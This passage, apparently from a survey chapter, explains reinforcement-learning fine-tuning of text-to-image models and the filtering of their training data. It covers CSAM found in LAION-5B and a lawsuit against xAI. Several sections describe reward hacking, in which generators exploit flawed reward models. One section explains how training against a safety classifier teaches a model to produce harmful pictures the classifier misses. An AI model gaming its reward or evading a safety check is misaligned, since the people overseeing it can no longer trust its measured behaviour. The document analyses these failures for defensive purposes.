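*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports that more than 200 papers have built on Flow-GRPO since mid-2025. DanceGRPO, released in the same month as Flow-GRPO, also makes the sampler random and applies group comparisons to video as well as images. DiffusionNFT adds noise to finished images, as ordinary training does, and contrasts high-reward images with low-reward ones. It does not use step probabilities.

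Other work tries to identify which steps were responsible for the reward. Flow-GRPO gives every step of a picture the same advantage, even if nine steps were good and one ruined it. *DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives each step its own reward. It runs the deterministic sampler to the end from every intermediate noisy picture and scores the result. A step's reward is the change in this score from before the step to after it. If the scores before and after three successive steps are 0.3, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.8, the rewards are 0.2, −0.05 and 0.35.

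These rewards also exposed a flaw in how Flow-GRPO adds noise. At its usual setting, nearly all the random paths lost reward at some late steps, which left only bad options to train on there. Deng and colleagues adjust the noise at each step until gains and losses in reward are roughly balanced. Their version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.97 on GenEval, 0.95 for lettering and 24.64 on PickScore.

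Finishing every intermediate picture properly took 19 GPU-hours per 20 training steps, compared with 11 when Deng and colleagues jumped to the end in a single step. But the single jump gave worse results than Flow-GRPO, presumably because the reward model was scoring blurry pictures. Letting several pictures share their early steps and branch later takes less computation, and differences in their rewards must then come from the later steps. Liu, He and Li report that one such method, BranchGRPO, cut training time by 55% compared with DanceGRPO and improved alignment.

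Some researchers have tried to do without an external reward. In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, Kim and Cho (2026) present SOLACE, a method that adds noise to a picture the model has made and measures how accurately the model predicts that noise. A smaller error gives a higher reward. They report gains in composition and lettering. They had to restrict training to the later 60% of the steps, because otherwise the model learned to make blank or textureless pictures, whose noise is easy to predict.

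Lee and colleagues found that this problem affects the reward in general. Among pictures for the same prompt, it mostly favours simple ones, with a correlation of −0.75 with the size of the compressed file. Given a correct and an incorrect picture for a GenEval prompt, it ranked the correct one higher only 48% of the time. Their alternative, CANDOR, measures the error with and without the prompt and rewards

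$$\log(\text{error without the prompt}) - \log(\text{error with the prompt})$$

A plain background makes both errors smaller, so its effect largely cancels out. The reward then mostly measures how much the prompt helps to explain the picture. It ranked the correct picture higher 60% of the time on GenEval, and the better picture higher 63% of the time for lettering. The signal is weak, but training averages it over many thousands of pictures.

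All of these results are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Method | Source of the reward | GenEval | Lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | Object detector or text reader | 0.63 → 0.95 | 0.59 → 0.92 |
| DenseGRPO | The same, for each step | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.59 → 0.95 |
| SOLACE, measured by Kim and Cho | The model's own error | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.61 → 0.67 |
| SOLACE, measured by Lee and colleagues | The model's own error | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.63 |
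| CANDOR | The model's error with and without the prompt | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.63 → 0.70 |

Lee and colleagues tested the public version of SOLACE and found almost no gain. They measured higher scores for the original model than Kim and Cho had, and lower ones for the trained model. CANDOR's improvement on GenEval is also small, since it scored 0.706 and stronger guidance alone raised the original model's score to 0.690. Its gain in lettering is more convincing, because guidance couldn't raise that score above 0.644.

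### New abilities or steadier ones

A higher score could mean that the model can now draw things it couldn't draw before, or that it now does on the first try what used to take several. To separate the two, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, had the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the public Flow-GRPO version each generate 32 pictures for every one of GenEval's 553 prompts. They then counted how many prompts each model got right on one try and how many it got right at least once in 32. They scored more strictly than GenEval does, counting a picture with too many objects as wrong.

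| Skill | Original, one try | Original, 32 tries | Trained, one try | Trained, 32 tries | Original tries needed to match one trained try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 97% | 5 |
| Colours of two objects | 37% | 90% | 79% | 98% | 8 |
| Position | 16% | 69% | 94% | 100% | More than 128 |

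For the first four skills, the original model could already handle nearly every prompt if given enough tries. Training mostly made it more reliable, an effect Zhang and Liu call sharpening.

On position, by contrast, the original model failed all 32 attempts at 31 of the 100 prompts, including ordinary ones like "a cup left of an umbrella". The trained model got these right 93% of the time, about as often as it did the prompts that the original could sometimes solve. The original model's problem was layout. In a larger sample, when it drew both objects for one of these prompts, it arranged them correctly only 5% of the time, compared with 98% after training. Zhang and Liu call this improvement "unlocking".

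Training that only reweights the model's own pictures can teach it something it never seemed to do, because a model that fails 32 or even 128 times may still have a small chance of succeeding. In the ideal aligned model with $\beta = 0.05$, one extra point of reward is enough to make a one-in-a-million arrangement the usual result.

In practice, the model may rarely produce that arrangement during training. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time, 79% of groups of 24 contain no success, and GenEval's reward gives no partial credit for a nearly correct position. Zhang and Liu's explanation is that training on some prompts improves results on others, as with Black and colleagues' dolphin. The original model tends not to follow words like "left of" in many prompts. Successes on the easier ones change parameters that all the prompts share, so results on the harder ones improve too. Position prompts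 also made up 41% of the training sample, which gave the model many chances to learn this correction.

Zhang and Liu tested this by training their own versions on position prompts while leaving out 20 of the 80 types of object. After 26,000 pictures, the gain equalled only one or two extra tries, and prompts that the original model had never solved barely improved. After 78,000 pictures, the model solved those prompts 45% of the time if training had included both objects, but only 11% to 14% of the time if it had left out one or both. Another 17,000 pictures changed little. The model seems to have learned to place particular objects and partly extended this to others, rather than simply learning what "left of" means. Each run used one GPU and a single random seed, so the exact figures could easily change.

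The version of Flow-GRPO trained on lettering showed both effects. Its success rate on the first try rose from 19% to 64%, and it wrote 37 of the 42 phrases that the original had never managed in 32 tries. I think "new ability" is a fair description for position and some of the lettering, since no reasonable number of tries with the original would have given a user the same result. Most of the other gains are better described as reliability. The GenEval total doesn't show this difference. On average, one picture from the trained model is equivalent to 31 from the original, but no single skill has a figure close to 31.

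### Choosing and steering without training

Where training only makes a model more reliable, a developer can get much of the benefit by generating several pictures and keeping the one with the highest reward. Zhang and Liu estimate that choosing the best of eight, using the same detector that supplied Flow-GRPO's reward, recovers 41% of the gain from training on position and 90% on the other five skills. Choosing from 32 pictures instead of eight raises the recovered share of the total gain from 73% to 85%.

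Choosing the best of eight pictures leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the developer can change the reward at any time. But each delivered picture takes eight times as much computation to generate, whereas the computation for training is mostly done once. Selection therefore suits someone who needs a few good pictures, while a service that makes millions is better off with training. Selection also can't make any picture more than eight times as likely as before. This limit prevents it from solving the hardest position prompts, but also reduces the damage a faulty reward can do.

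Steering uses the reward before the picture is finished. Suppose we want samples from the ideal aligned model, whose probabilities are the reference model's multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. At each noise level, its score is

$$\nabla \log p^*_t(x_t \mid c) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid c) + \nabla \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(c, x_0)/\beta} \mid x_t\big]$$

where the average runs over all the pictures that the reference model might still reach from $x_t$. In principle, adding the last term to each step gives the result of perfect training without changing a single parameter. In practice, nobody can compute that average exactly. A common shortcut replaces it with the reward of the estimated finished picture, $\hat{x}_0$, so the extra push becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\nabla r(c, \hat{x}_0)$. Early on, $\hat{x}_0$ is a blur, so the push is least reliable while the layout is still taking shape.

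If the reward has no gradient, the sampler can instead try several random next steps, estimate where each one leads, and continue from the best. A flow model's deterministic sampler produces only one next step, so this search needs added randomness too. Liu and colleagues mention a study that adds randomness for this purpose.

Developers can also combine steering with training. Euphonium, by Liu, He and Li, adds the gradient of a reward model that scores intermediate steps to the random sampler while training a video generator. Training converged 1.66 times faster because the model had better videos to learn from.

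## Images that raise the reward without getting better

If reinforcement learning goes on long enough, the reward often keeps rising while the images get worse. This kind of reward hacking is often obvious at a glance.

### What goes wrong in the pictures

How the images degrade depends on the reward model. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight flow model, with two reward models. With HPS v2, the colours became oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores pictures, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

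Rewards computed by programs cause other problems. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write text correctly. The words took up more and more of each picture until little else was left, presumably because text-recognition software can easily read large letters.

Some failures are visible only when several pictures are compared. After training on PickScore, the same model drew nearly identical faces from different random seeds, often on badly proportioned bodies. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, repeatedly asked a trained model for a beautiful young woman and kept getting almost the same expression from the same angle.

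### Catching it while the reward rises

Researchers check for hacking by scoring the pictures with models that had no part in the training. Wang, Liang and colleagues average three such judges, scaled so that the original model gets 1:

| Reward used in training | Score on that reward | Average of the held-out judges |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector (GenEval) | 0.63 → 0.94 | 1.00 → 0.84 |
| Text reader | 0.58 → 0.94 | 1.00 → 0.88 |
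| PickScore | 21.5 → 23.1 | 1.00 → 1.16 |

In the last row, the held-out judges scored the model with the identical faces higher than the original. A held-out judge can only catch failures it doesn't share with the reward. These judges were trained on similar human votes, so they probably share PickScore's biases, and they score one picture at a time, so they can't detect repetition across pictures.

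Human raters can spot a distorted body in a single picture, but they need to see several pictures for the same prompt to notice that the faces match. Diversity measures automate this comparison. A program generates a group of pictures for one prompt, turns each into a feature vector, and averages the distances between them. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that this average fell from 21.8 to 15.6 when Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on GenEval's reward without a KL penalty. A model that produces varied but poor pictures also scores well on diversity, so quality has to be measured too.

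### Four rewards with the same blind spot

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared rewards on Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model. They trained its one-billion-parameter version for about 3,000 steps on each of these:

| Reward | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| HPS, trained on human votes | Visual appeal | Garish colours and less accurate objects; the scores collapsed soon after 1,200 steps |
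| Grounding DINO, an object detector | Presence of the requested objects | Visual appeal; scenes became simple and centred on the objects |
| ORM, a multimodal model that judges fit to the prompt | Fit to the prompt | Much the same as with the detector |
| HPS and Grounding DINO together | Both, moderately | Colours were still oversaturated |

All four also produced defects such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged into a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one with defects like these. HPS scored the clean picture higher 53% of the time, which is close to chance. A popular predictor of aesthetic ratings did so 42% of the time, and ImageReward, the best existing reward, 68%. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the pairs.

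The proposed remedy, ArtifactReward, prompts a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model with a question about whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probability of "no" as an extra reward. The model needs no training; a program refines only the wording of the question, using about 200 labelled pictures. ArtifactReward scored 80% on the pairs.

Adding it to HPS raised realism, as judged by GPT-4o on the WISE benchmark, from 0.452 to 0.576, and adding it to the detector raised realism from 0.410 to 0.555. The aesthetic score of the HPS model fell from 0.612 to 0.547, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

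The same benchmark shows that a flawed reward can still help a weak model. The small Janus-Pro scored only 0.355 for realism before training, so training on HPS alone improved it. In the seven-billion-parameter version, HPS alone lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and slightly reduced fit to the prompt, while the aesthetic score rose. ArtifactReward raised that model's realism to 0.661.

### How normalisation magnifies small errors

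Flow-GRPO's published formula gives rewards of 0.601, 0.600, 0.600 and 0.599 the same advantages as rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5: about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Wang, Li and colleagues call the first case an "illusory advantage".

Suppose the true differences in quality within a group have a standard deviation of $s$, and the reward model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of $n$. The correlation between a picture's advantage and its true quality is then

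$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + n^2}}$$

With $n = 0.002$, the correlation is 0.995 when $s = 0.02$ but only 0.45 when $s = 0.001$.

Consistent biases in a reward model remain after random errors have largely cancelled out over thousands of groups. If the model scores saturated pictures slightly higher, the more saturated ones rank higher in every group of otherwise equal pictures. Dividing by the group's small spread in scores then makes the update as large as it would be for a big difference in score.

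Removing the division helps only a little. In He and colleagues' GenEval training, it raised the HPSv3 score from 6.73 to 6.91, while the original model had scored 9.70. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, go further and raise each picture's lead $\Delta r$ to a power:

$$A = \text{sign}(\Delta r)\,|\Delta r|^{1+\gamma}$$

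With $\gamma = 1$, a lead ten times as large counts a hundred times as much, so tiny leads have little effect. The method then divides the weighted leads by the spread of the whole batch to keep training stable. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.67 on GenEval after this training, compared with 0.54 after DanceGRPO with the same rewards.

### How clipping fails

Wang, Liang and colleagues found that the clipping in Flow-GRPO, which should limit how much training changes each step, never took effect for images with positive advantages.

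In language models, clipping acts on the probabilities of tokens, but here it acts on draws from a normal distribution. Let $d$ be how far the predicted mean has moved since the model made the picture, measured in standard deviations of the step's fresh noise $\varepsilon$. The ratio $\rho_t$ between the new and old probabilities is then given by

$$\log \rho_t = d \cdot \varepsilon - \tfrac{1}{2}\|d\|^2$$

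The first term is positive as often as negative, but the second is never positive, so the typical ratio is below 1. These experiments allow the ratio to change by only 0.0001, so even a small shift matters. If the ratios at one step centre on 0.9998 with a standard deviation of 0.0001, about 84% are below the lower limit of 0.9999, while only about one in 740 is above the upper limit of 1.0001. Clipping then blocks most of the updates that would make low-scoring pictures less likely, but almost none of those that would make high-scoring pictures more likely.

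The spread of the ratios also depends on how much noise a step adds. In Flow-GRPO, clipping at the lower limit happened only at the last step, and gradient size varied about twentyfold between steps.

GRPO-Guard restores the missing $\frac{1}{2}\|d\|^2$, rescales the ratios so that one limit suits every step, and evens out the gradients to within a factor of about 2.5. It needs no extra model and no KL penalty. After training on lettering, the average of the held-out judges was 0.99 instead of 0.88, with almost the same accuracy. After training on GenEval, it was 0.89 instead of 0.84, so most of the damage remained. Human raters clearly preferred the GRPO-Guard versions when they compared 100 pairs of pictures. Wang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping can't remove flaws in the reward model.

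### Changing the reward

Pref-GRPO has a vision-language model compare every pair of pictures in a group, and rewards each picture by the share of comparisons it wins rather than by an absolute score. On Wang, Li and colleagues' own benchmark of prompt following, Pref-GRPO raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 61.3 to 69.5. Training on UnifiedReward's scores instead raised it to 63.6, and training on HPS v2 lowered it to 58.8. Pref-GRPO also did best on three quality measures that none of the training runs had used.

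The comparisons take a lot of compute because the judge has to reason about every pair of pictures. A group of 8 has 28 pairs, and a group of 24 has 276. Wang, Li and colleagues trained on 64 GPUs with groups of 8.

It is less clear that the gains come from using wins as the reward. The pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, is a different model from the one that gave absolute scores, and it may simply be better. Using wins also doesn't stop small differences from being magnified. If a judge ranks four nearly identical pictures consistently, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however small the differences. Pairwise rewards therefore help if the judge is more reliable when comparing similar pictures, but a judge that always picks the more colourful of two equally good pictures will still train the generator to oversaturate.

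### Restraining the model selectively

A KL penalty on every picture prevents much of the damage but slows learning. GARDO, by He and colleagues, applies the penalty only where the reward looks suspect. It ranks each picture within the batch by the training reward and again by two lightweight reward models, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. If the training reward measures lettering, for example, a picture that beats 95% of the batch on that reward but only 30% on the other two gets an uncertainty of 0.65. GARDO penalizes only the most uncertain pictures, about 10% of them.

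GARDO also replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the trained one whenever the two have drifted too far apart. Finally, it multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which favours good pictures that differ from the rest. These are the results after 2,000 training steps on GenEval:

| Version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
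|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every picture, no division by spread | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO kept the full gain in GenEval and avoided most of the loss in HPSv3. The extra reward models add little computation, but they help only if they don't share the main reward's flaw. The diversity result overstates GARDO's performance because its bonus and the diversity measure use the same feature vectors.

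DDRL, which Liu, He and Li describe in their survey, keeps the model close to a dataset instead of to an earlier version of itself. Its penalty is the forward KL divergence from the data to the model, which grows when the model stops producing kinds of pictures found in the data. Minimising that divergence means continuing ordinary training on the dataset during reinforcement learning. The developer therefore needs suitable pictures and the computation to train on them, and the model keeps learning any flaws in them.

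### Rewarding variety

Even a perfectly accurate reward can destroy variety. Liu, Huang and colleagues divide a model's pictures for one prompt into kinds, such as different layouts. If kind $k$ has share $w_k$ and average reward $\bar r_k$, training without a penalty changes its share at the rate

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\,(\bar r_k - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average over all kinds. Any kind that scores slightly above the rest keeps growing until it is the only one left.

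DiverseGRPO counters this by rewarding rare pictures. It clusters the pictures for a prompt by visual similarity and gives each one a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{N/n_k}$, where $N$ is the number of pictures and $n_k$ the number in its cluster. If 15 of 16 portraits face forward and one is in profile, the factor is 4 for the profile and 1.03 for the others.

About two thirds of the loss of diversity occurs in the first third of the denoising steps, where the usual KL penalty is weakest because its formula divides by the noise. So DiverseGRPO also drops that division for the first four steps and removes the penalty from the rest.

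DiverseGRPO's images were 14% to 19% more diverse than Flow-GRPO's across two generators and two rewards, with about the same quality scores. DiverseGRPO forms its clusters with the same similarity model used to measure this diversity, but its images also stayed closer to the original model's on other measures. The Flow-GRPO baseline had no KL penalty, so we can't tell from this comparison how much DiverseGRPO improves on Flow-GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty.

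### The remedies side by side

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*, tested some of these remedies on one generator, Z-Image. Their own method, CCR, nudges the model during training in the direction that guidance would have pushed the original. The quality column is the rating of an automatic judge called DeQA:

| Version of Z-Image | GenEval, when trained on it | Quality | PickScore, when trained on it | Quality |
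|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original without guidance | 0.258 | 3.02 | 0.713 | 3.02 |
| Original with strong guidance | 0.667 | 3.92 | 0.770 | 3.92 |
| Weak KL penalty | 0.938 | 3.24 | 0.842 | 3.71 |
| KL penalty 100 times stronger | 0.952 | 3.17 | 0.830 | 3.47 |
| DDRL | 0.923 | 3.64 | 0.814 | 3.77 |
| GARDO | 0.758 | 3.36 | 0.749 | 2.47 |
| CCR | 0.960 | 4.33 | 0.830 | 4.35 |

A stronger KL penalty didn't restore quality, DDRL helped somewhat, and GARDO did far worse than in its own paper. GARDO's result is weak evidence against it, because its rivals ran the test and used a generator that He and colleagues hadn't tuned it for. DDRL was also at a disadvantage, because Zheng and colleagues tied it to pictures from another generator instead of real ones. The test leaves out Pref-GRPO and DiverseGRPO, measures quality with automatic scores, and doesn't measure diversity.

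The choice of generator matters too. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, ordinary training did less harm and CCR had a smaller advantage.

### If the reward is a safety classifier

A developer could use a safety classifier's output as the reward. Suppose 10 out of 100 pictures for some prompt are harmful and the classifier catches nine. Training the model to avoid everything the classifier flags leaves 91 kinds of picture, one of them harmful. The classifier now flags nothing, but about 1.1% of the pictures are still harmful, down from 10%. Its recall on this model's harmful pictures has fallen from 90% to zero, so using it again as a filter after release would add no protection.

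A second reward for following the prompt could make this worse. If the prompt asks for a threatening picture, the highest total reward goes to a picture whose threat the classifier doesn't recognise, and training would make such pictures more common. Classifiers that are weak on harassment or unfamiliar hate symbols could miss many of them.

Using the classifier's probability as the score can also push the model towards ever tamer pictures. Even when every picture in a group is harmless, the probabilities may differ slightly, and normalisation would turn those differences into strong updates. A pass-or-fail score avoids this because when every picture passes, they all get the same score.

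Developers would still need people and a different classifier to check the result. They could also copy GARDO and apply a penalty where several classifiers disagree. But classifiers often disagree because their makers define "unsafe" differently, so someone would first have to decide which definition the generator should follow.

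## Filtering the training data

Developers can remove unwanted pictures before training so that the model has no examples of them to imitate. Preference training and reinforcement learning come later, after the model has learned from whatever its developers collected.

### Steps in the pipeline

The first check compares each picture with lists of known child abuse images. Child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation share these lists as hashes, short codes that a program computes from a file, without passing the images around. A cryptographic hash changes completely if the file changes at all, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, describes how a picture looks and can still match a resized or compressed copy, but neither kind of hash can find an image that nobody has reported.

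Developers use classifiers to find everything else. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI defined what counted as violent or sexual, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples of each, and trained a classifier. People then labelled images it had flagged, and training on those labels reduced the number of acceptable images it flagged by mistake. To find the kinds of images it missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which violent or sexual images they tended to miss, and had people label similar images from the full collection.

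A classifier scores each picture, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a picture is removed. OpenAI set its thresholds to catch nearly all unwanted pictures, even though this meant removing many good ones too. It reasoned that a developer can train a model on more data later but will struggle to remove what the model has already learned.

Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, give the counts for a recent open dataset that began with 2.9 billion captioned pictures:

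| Stage | Pictures removed | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size and attractiveness, merging of sources, first removal of duplicates | Nearly all | 121.1 million |
| Check against a vetted list of web pictures | 1.29 million | |
| Three classifiers for sexual content | 1.19 million | 118.6 million |
| Further removal of duplicates and near-duplicates | 7.2 million | 111.5 million |
| Small pictures, stock-photo sites and watermarks | 7.6 million | 103.8 million |

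A picture had to pass all three classifiers to stay in the training data. Aubin and colleagues then inspected the pictures most similar to a few explicit ones and found nothing harmful, but they warn that no pipeline guarantees complete coverage.

Removing near-duplicate images from the training data can reduce how often a model copies its training images. When OpenAI gave an early model 50,000 captions from its training set, a few hundred of the resulting images were copies of training images. After OpenAI removed almost a quarter of the dataset as near-duplicates and retrained the model, the same test produced no copies, and human raters slightly preferred the new model's images.

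Filtering has to happen before training. A developer who later finds that the filter missed a category of content must either retrain the model or try to remove the concept from it.

### Small error rates in large collections

Suppose one in a thousand pictures in a collection of 5 billion breaks the rules. Even a classifier that catches 99% of the bad pictures and wrongly flags only 1% of the good ones would miss 50,000 of the 5 million bad pictures and discard about 50 million good ones. About ten of every eleven pictures it removed would be good.

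With a lower threshold, the filter might catch 99.9% of the bad pictures and wrongly flag 5% of the good ones. That would leave only 5,000 bad pictures but discard about 250 million good ones. OpenAI accepted a similar tradeoff with DALL·E 2. Its filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's rules.

The rarer the target, the more false alarms a classifier raises for each image it correctly flags. If the collection contains 1,000 abuse images, the first classifier flags about 50,000 innocent pictures for every abuse image it finds. That is too many for people to review, and it still misses ten of the abuse images. Matching hashes avoids most of these false alarms, but it can only find abuse images that are already known.

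### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures on the web, compiled by the non-profit LAION. Stability AI used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. LAION had filtered the list for abuse material before releasing it, but in December 2023 Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* showed that some had got through. Thiel found it by combining hash matching with classifiers and a search for pictures similar to known abuse images.

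404 Media reported that researchers had found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in a popular AI training dataset, of which outside parties had confirmed 1,008. The researchers had examined about 32 million entries and thought their count was probably "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). They did not view any abuse material themselves and reported the links to child-protection organisations, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

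LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports checking the old list of links against 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and others from Thiel. Nobody had to open a suspect link, because LAION had computed hashes for the linked pictures in 2023 to guard against tampering. The check found 2,236 matches, and LAION estimates that about half of those links were dead.

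LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but it is one only for material its partners knew about by July 2024. Thiel's search had found new candidates that outsiders later verified, so the partners' lists can't have been complete.

LAION also removed pictures that an automatic classifier had scored as probably unsafe. One version of Re-LAION-5B drops about 65 million entries that score above 0.95 and have suspicious words in their text. A stricter version uses a threshold of 0.45 and drops 176 million. LAION chose 0.95 because it was the lowest score among the matches, but 92 of Thiel's samples scored lower, according to LAION's log. LAION concluded that filters alone "are not reliable enough" and urged other developers to use hash lists too.

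Cleaning the list did not change models already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing those models where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that Runway, a partner of Stability AI, had recently removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The removal did not disable copies that people had already downloaded.

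Thiel could audit LAION-5B because it was public, but outsiders can't audit the training data for Grok, xAI's chatbot. In late August 2026 an abuse survivor filed a proposed class action in California, alleging that xAI had trained Grok on real abuse images, including images of her. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* (2026) explains that the argument rests partly on an inference that abuse images posted on the social network X were probably used, because Grok's terms treat posts there as training material. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports the further allegation that xAI trains Grok on the chatbot's own abusive outputs.

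According to the complaint, the survivor's images have well-known hashes. If so, hash matching should have caught at least the exact copies, so it is important to know what checks xAI ran. xAI did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. As of early September 2026, no ruling on the allegations had been reported.

### When a filter removes more women than men

Filters wrongly discard some kinds of acceptable images more often than others. OpenAI found that its filters for DALL·E 2 made the word "woman" 14% less common in captions and "man" only 6% less common. It suspected that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men and that the classifiers were biased. OpenAI had also trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one with filtering and one without. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than of women, and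 the filtered version produced almost only images of men.

The change in word counts seems too small to explain this by itself, since it would turn an even split into about 48 to 52. Perhaps the filter removed more images of women in some settings than in others.

OpenAI's correction was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice during training restores the balance. To do this without listing every category, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight is then

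$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

A picture that the classifier rates as 80% likely to come from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 4. The classifier must not be too accurate, or it will learn the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of picture that the filter made scarcer.

With these weights, both words were within 1% of their original frequency, and the model's pictures moved much closer to those of the unfiltered model. But the method can't restore kinds of pictures that the filter removed completely. It is also designed only to match the unfiltered data, which already favoured male chief executives. OpenAI later rewrote prompts to try to reduce that older imbalance.

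### Training with and without the unwanted pictures

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator, with 1.2 billion parameters, on datasets containing different shares of unsafe pictures. They then gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to produce unsafe pictures:

| Unsafe share of the training data | Training pictures | Unsafe pictures produced |
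|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 million | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 7.9 million | 20.6% |
| 5% | 8.2 million | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 8.6 million | 26.4% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 26.2% |

The datasets in the second and last rows contain the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, so the share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The unsafe pictures that filtering misses in a huge dataset are therefore less worrying for most kinds of content, though no developer can accept abuse images in any quantity. Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality. It also made no difference on the 1,000 harmless prompts, where about 1% of pictures counted as unsafe in every version.

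More surprisingly, the rate was 16.6% for a model trained on no pictures labelled unsafe. To check whether the filter had missed some unsafe pictures, Friedrich and colleagues removed every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. Most of their training pictures were AI-generated, but using real ones raised the rate to 23.1%. Replacing the text encoder with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings lowered the rate to 9.6%, a larger drop than the stricter filtering achieved.

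Filtering had the clearest effect on nudity and sexual content, and no consistent effect on images of hate or self-harm. A model needs training images of naked bodies to draw one convincingly, but it can draw a humiliating scene by combining ordinary people and objects.

Filtering did reduce quality in a second experiment. In *Pristine Models*, Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 classes, and treated everything except 131 classes of dogs and similar animals as if it were unsafe. For one generator, training without the "unsafe" classes worsened FID, which measures distance from real pictures, from 7.92 to 10.72. The two results are compatible because Friedrich and colleagues removed about 1% of their data, whereas Rajan and colleagues removed 869 of the 1,000 classes. A filter for nudity may barely affect quality, but one that also removes every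 weapon, celebrity and cartoon character could reduce it considerably.

Rajan and colleagues propose keeping the unsafe pictures in the training data but confining what the network learns about their unsafe content to a removable part. For example, their program splits the caption "a dark assault rifle resting on sand" so that the removable part receives "an assault rifle", while a shared part receives "a dark object resting on sand" and can learn about light and sand. The developer deletes the removable part after training. FID was then 8.35, and an image classifier almost never recognised a banned class in the model's pictures. When the model was trained on all the data in the ordinary way, the classifier recognised the requested banned class 67% of the time.

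They also tested a simpler form of relabelling, which hides the banned names in the captions and leaves the network unchanged. The classifier then recognised the banned class in 3% of pictures. But on a measure of variety, the model's pictures still covered 44% of the range of real pictures from those classes, compared with less than 10% for models that had never seen them. Hiding the names made the pictures harder to request without removing all of the model's ability to draw them.

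### Harm made from harmless parts

Filters check training pictures one at a time, but a generator can combine what it learned from many. A model trained on separate pictures of crowds, flags and burning cars can draw a riot even if no training picture shows one.

*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 generators on 51 pairs of concepts that are harmless separately but together can suggest something harmful, such as drug use or contempt for a religion. The prompts used ordinary language, with no tricks to get past a filter. FLUX.1 drew both concepts more than 99% of the time and avoided the harmful meaning in only 1.6% of cases. Some weaker models looked safer because they failed to draw both concepts.

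Removing one of the concepts in a harmful combination from the training data would prevent the combination, but it would also prevent every innocent use of that concept. On child safety, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses* (2025) finds that filtering out pictures of children gives closed models limited protection and open-weight models none, and makes the ordinary pictures of children they generate worse.

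### Putting the material back

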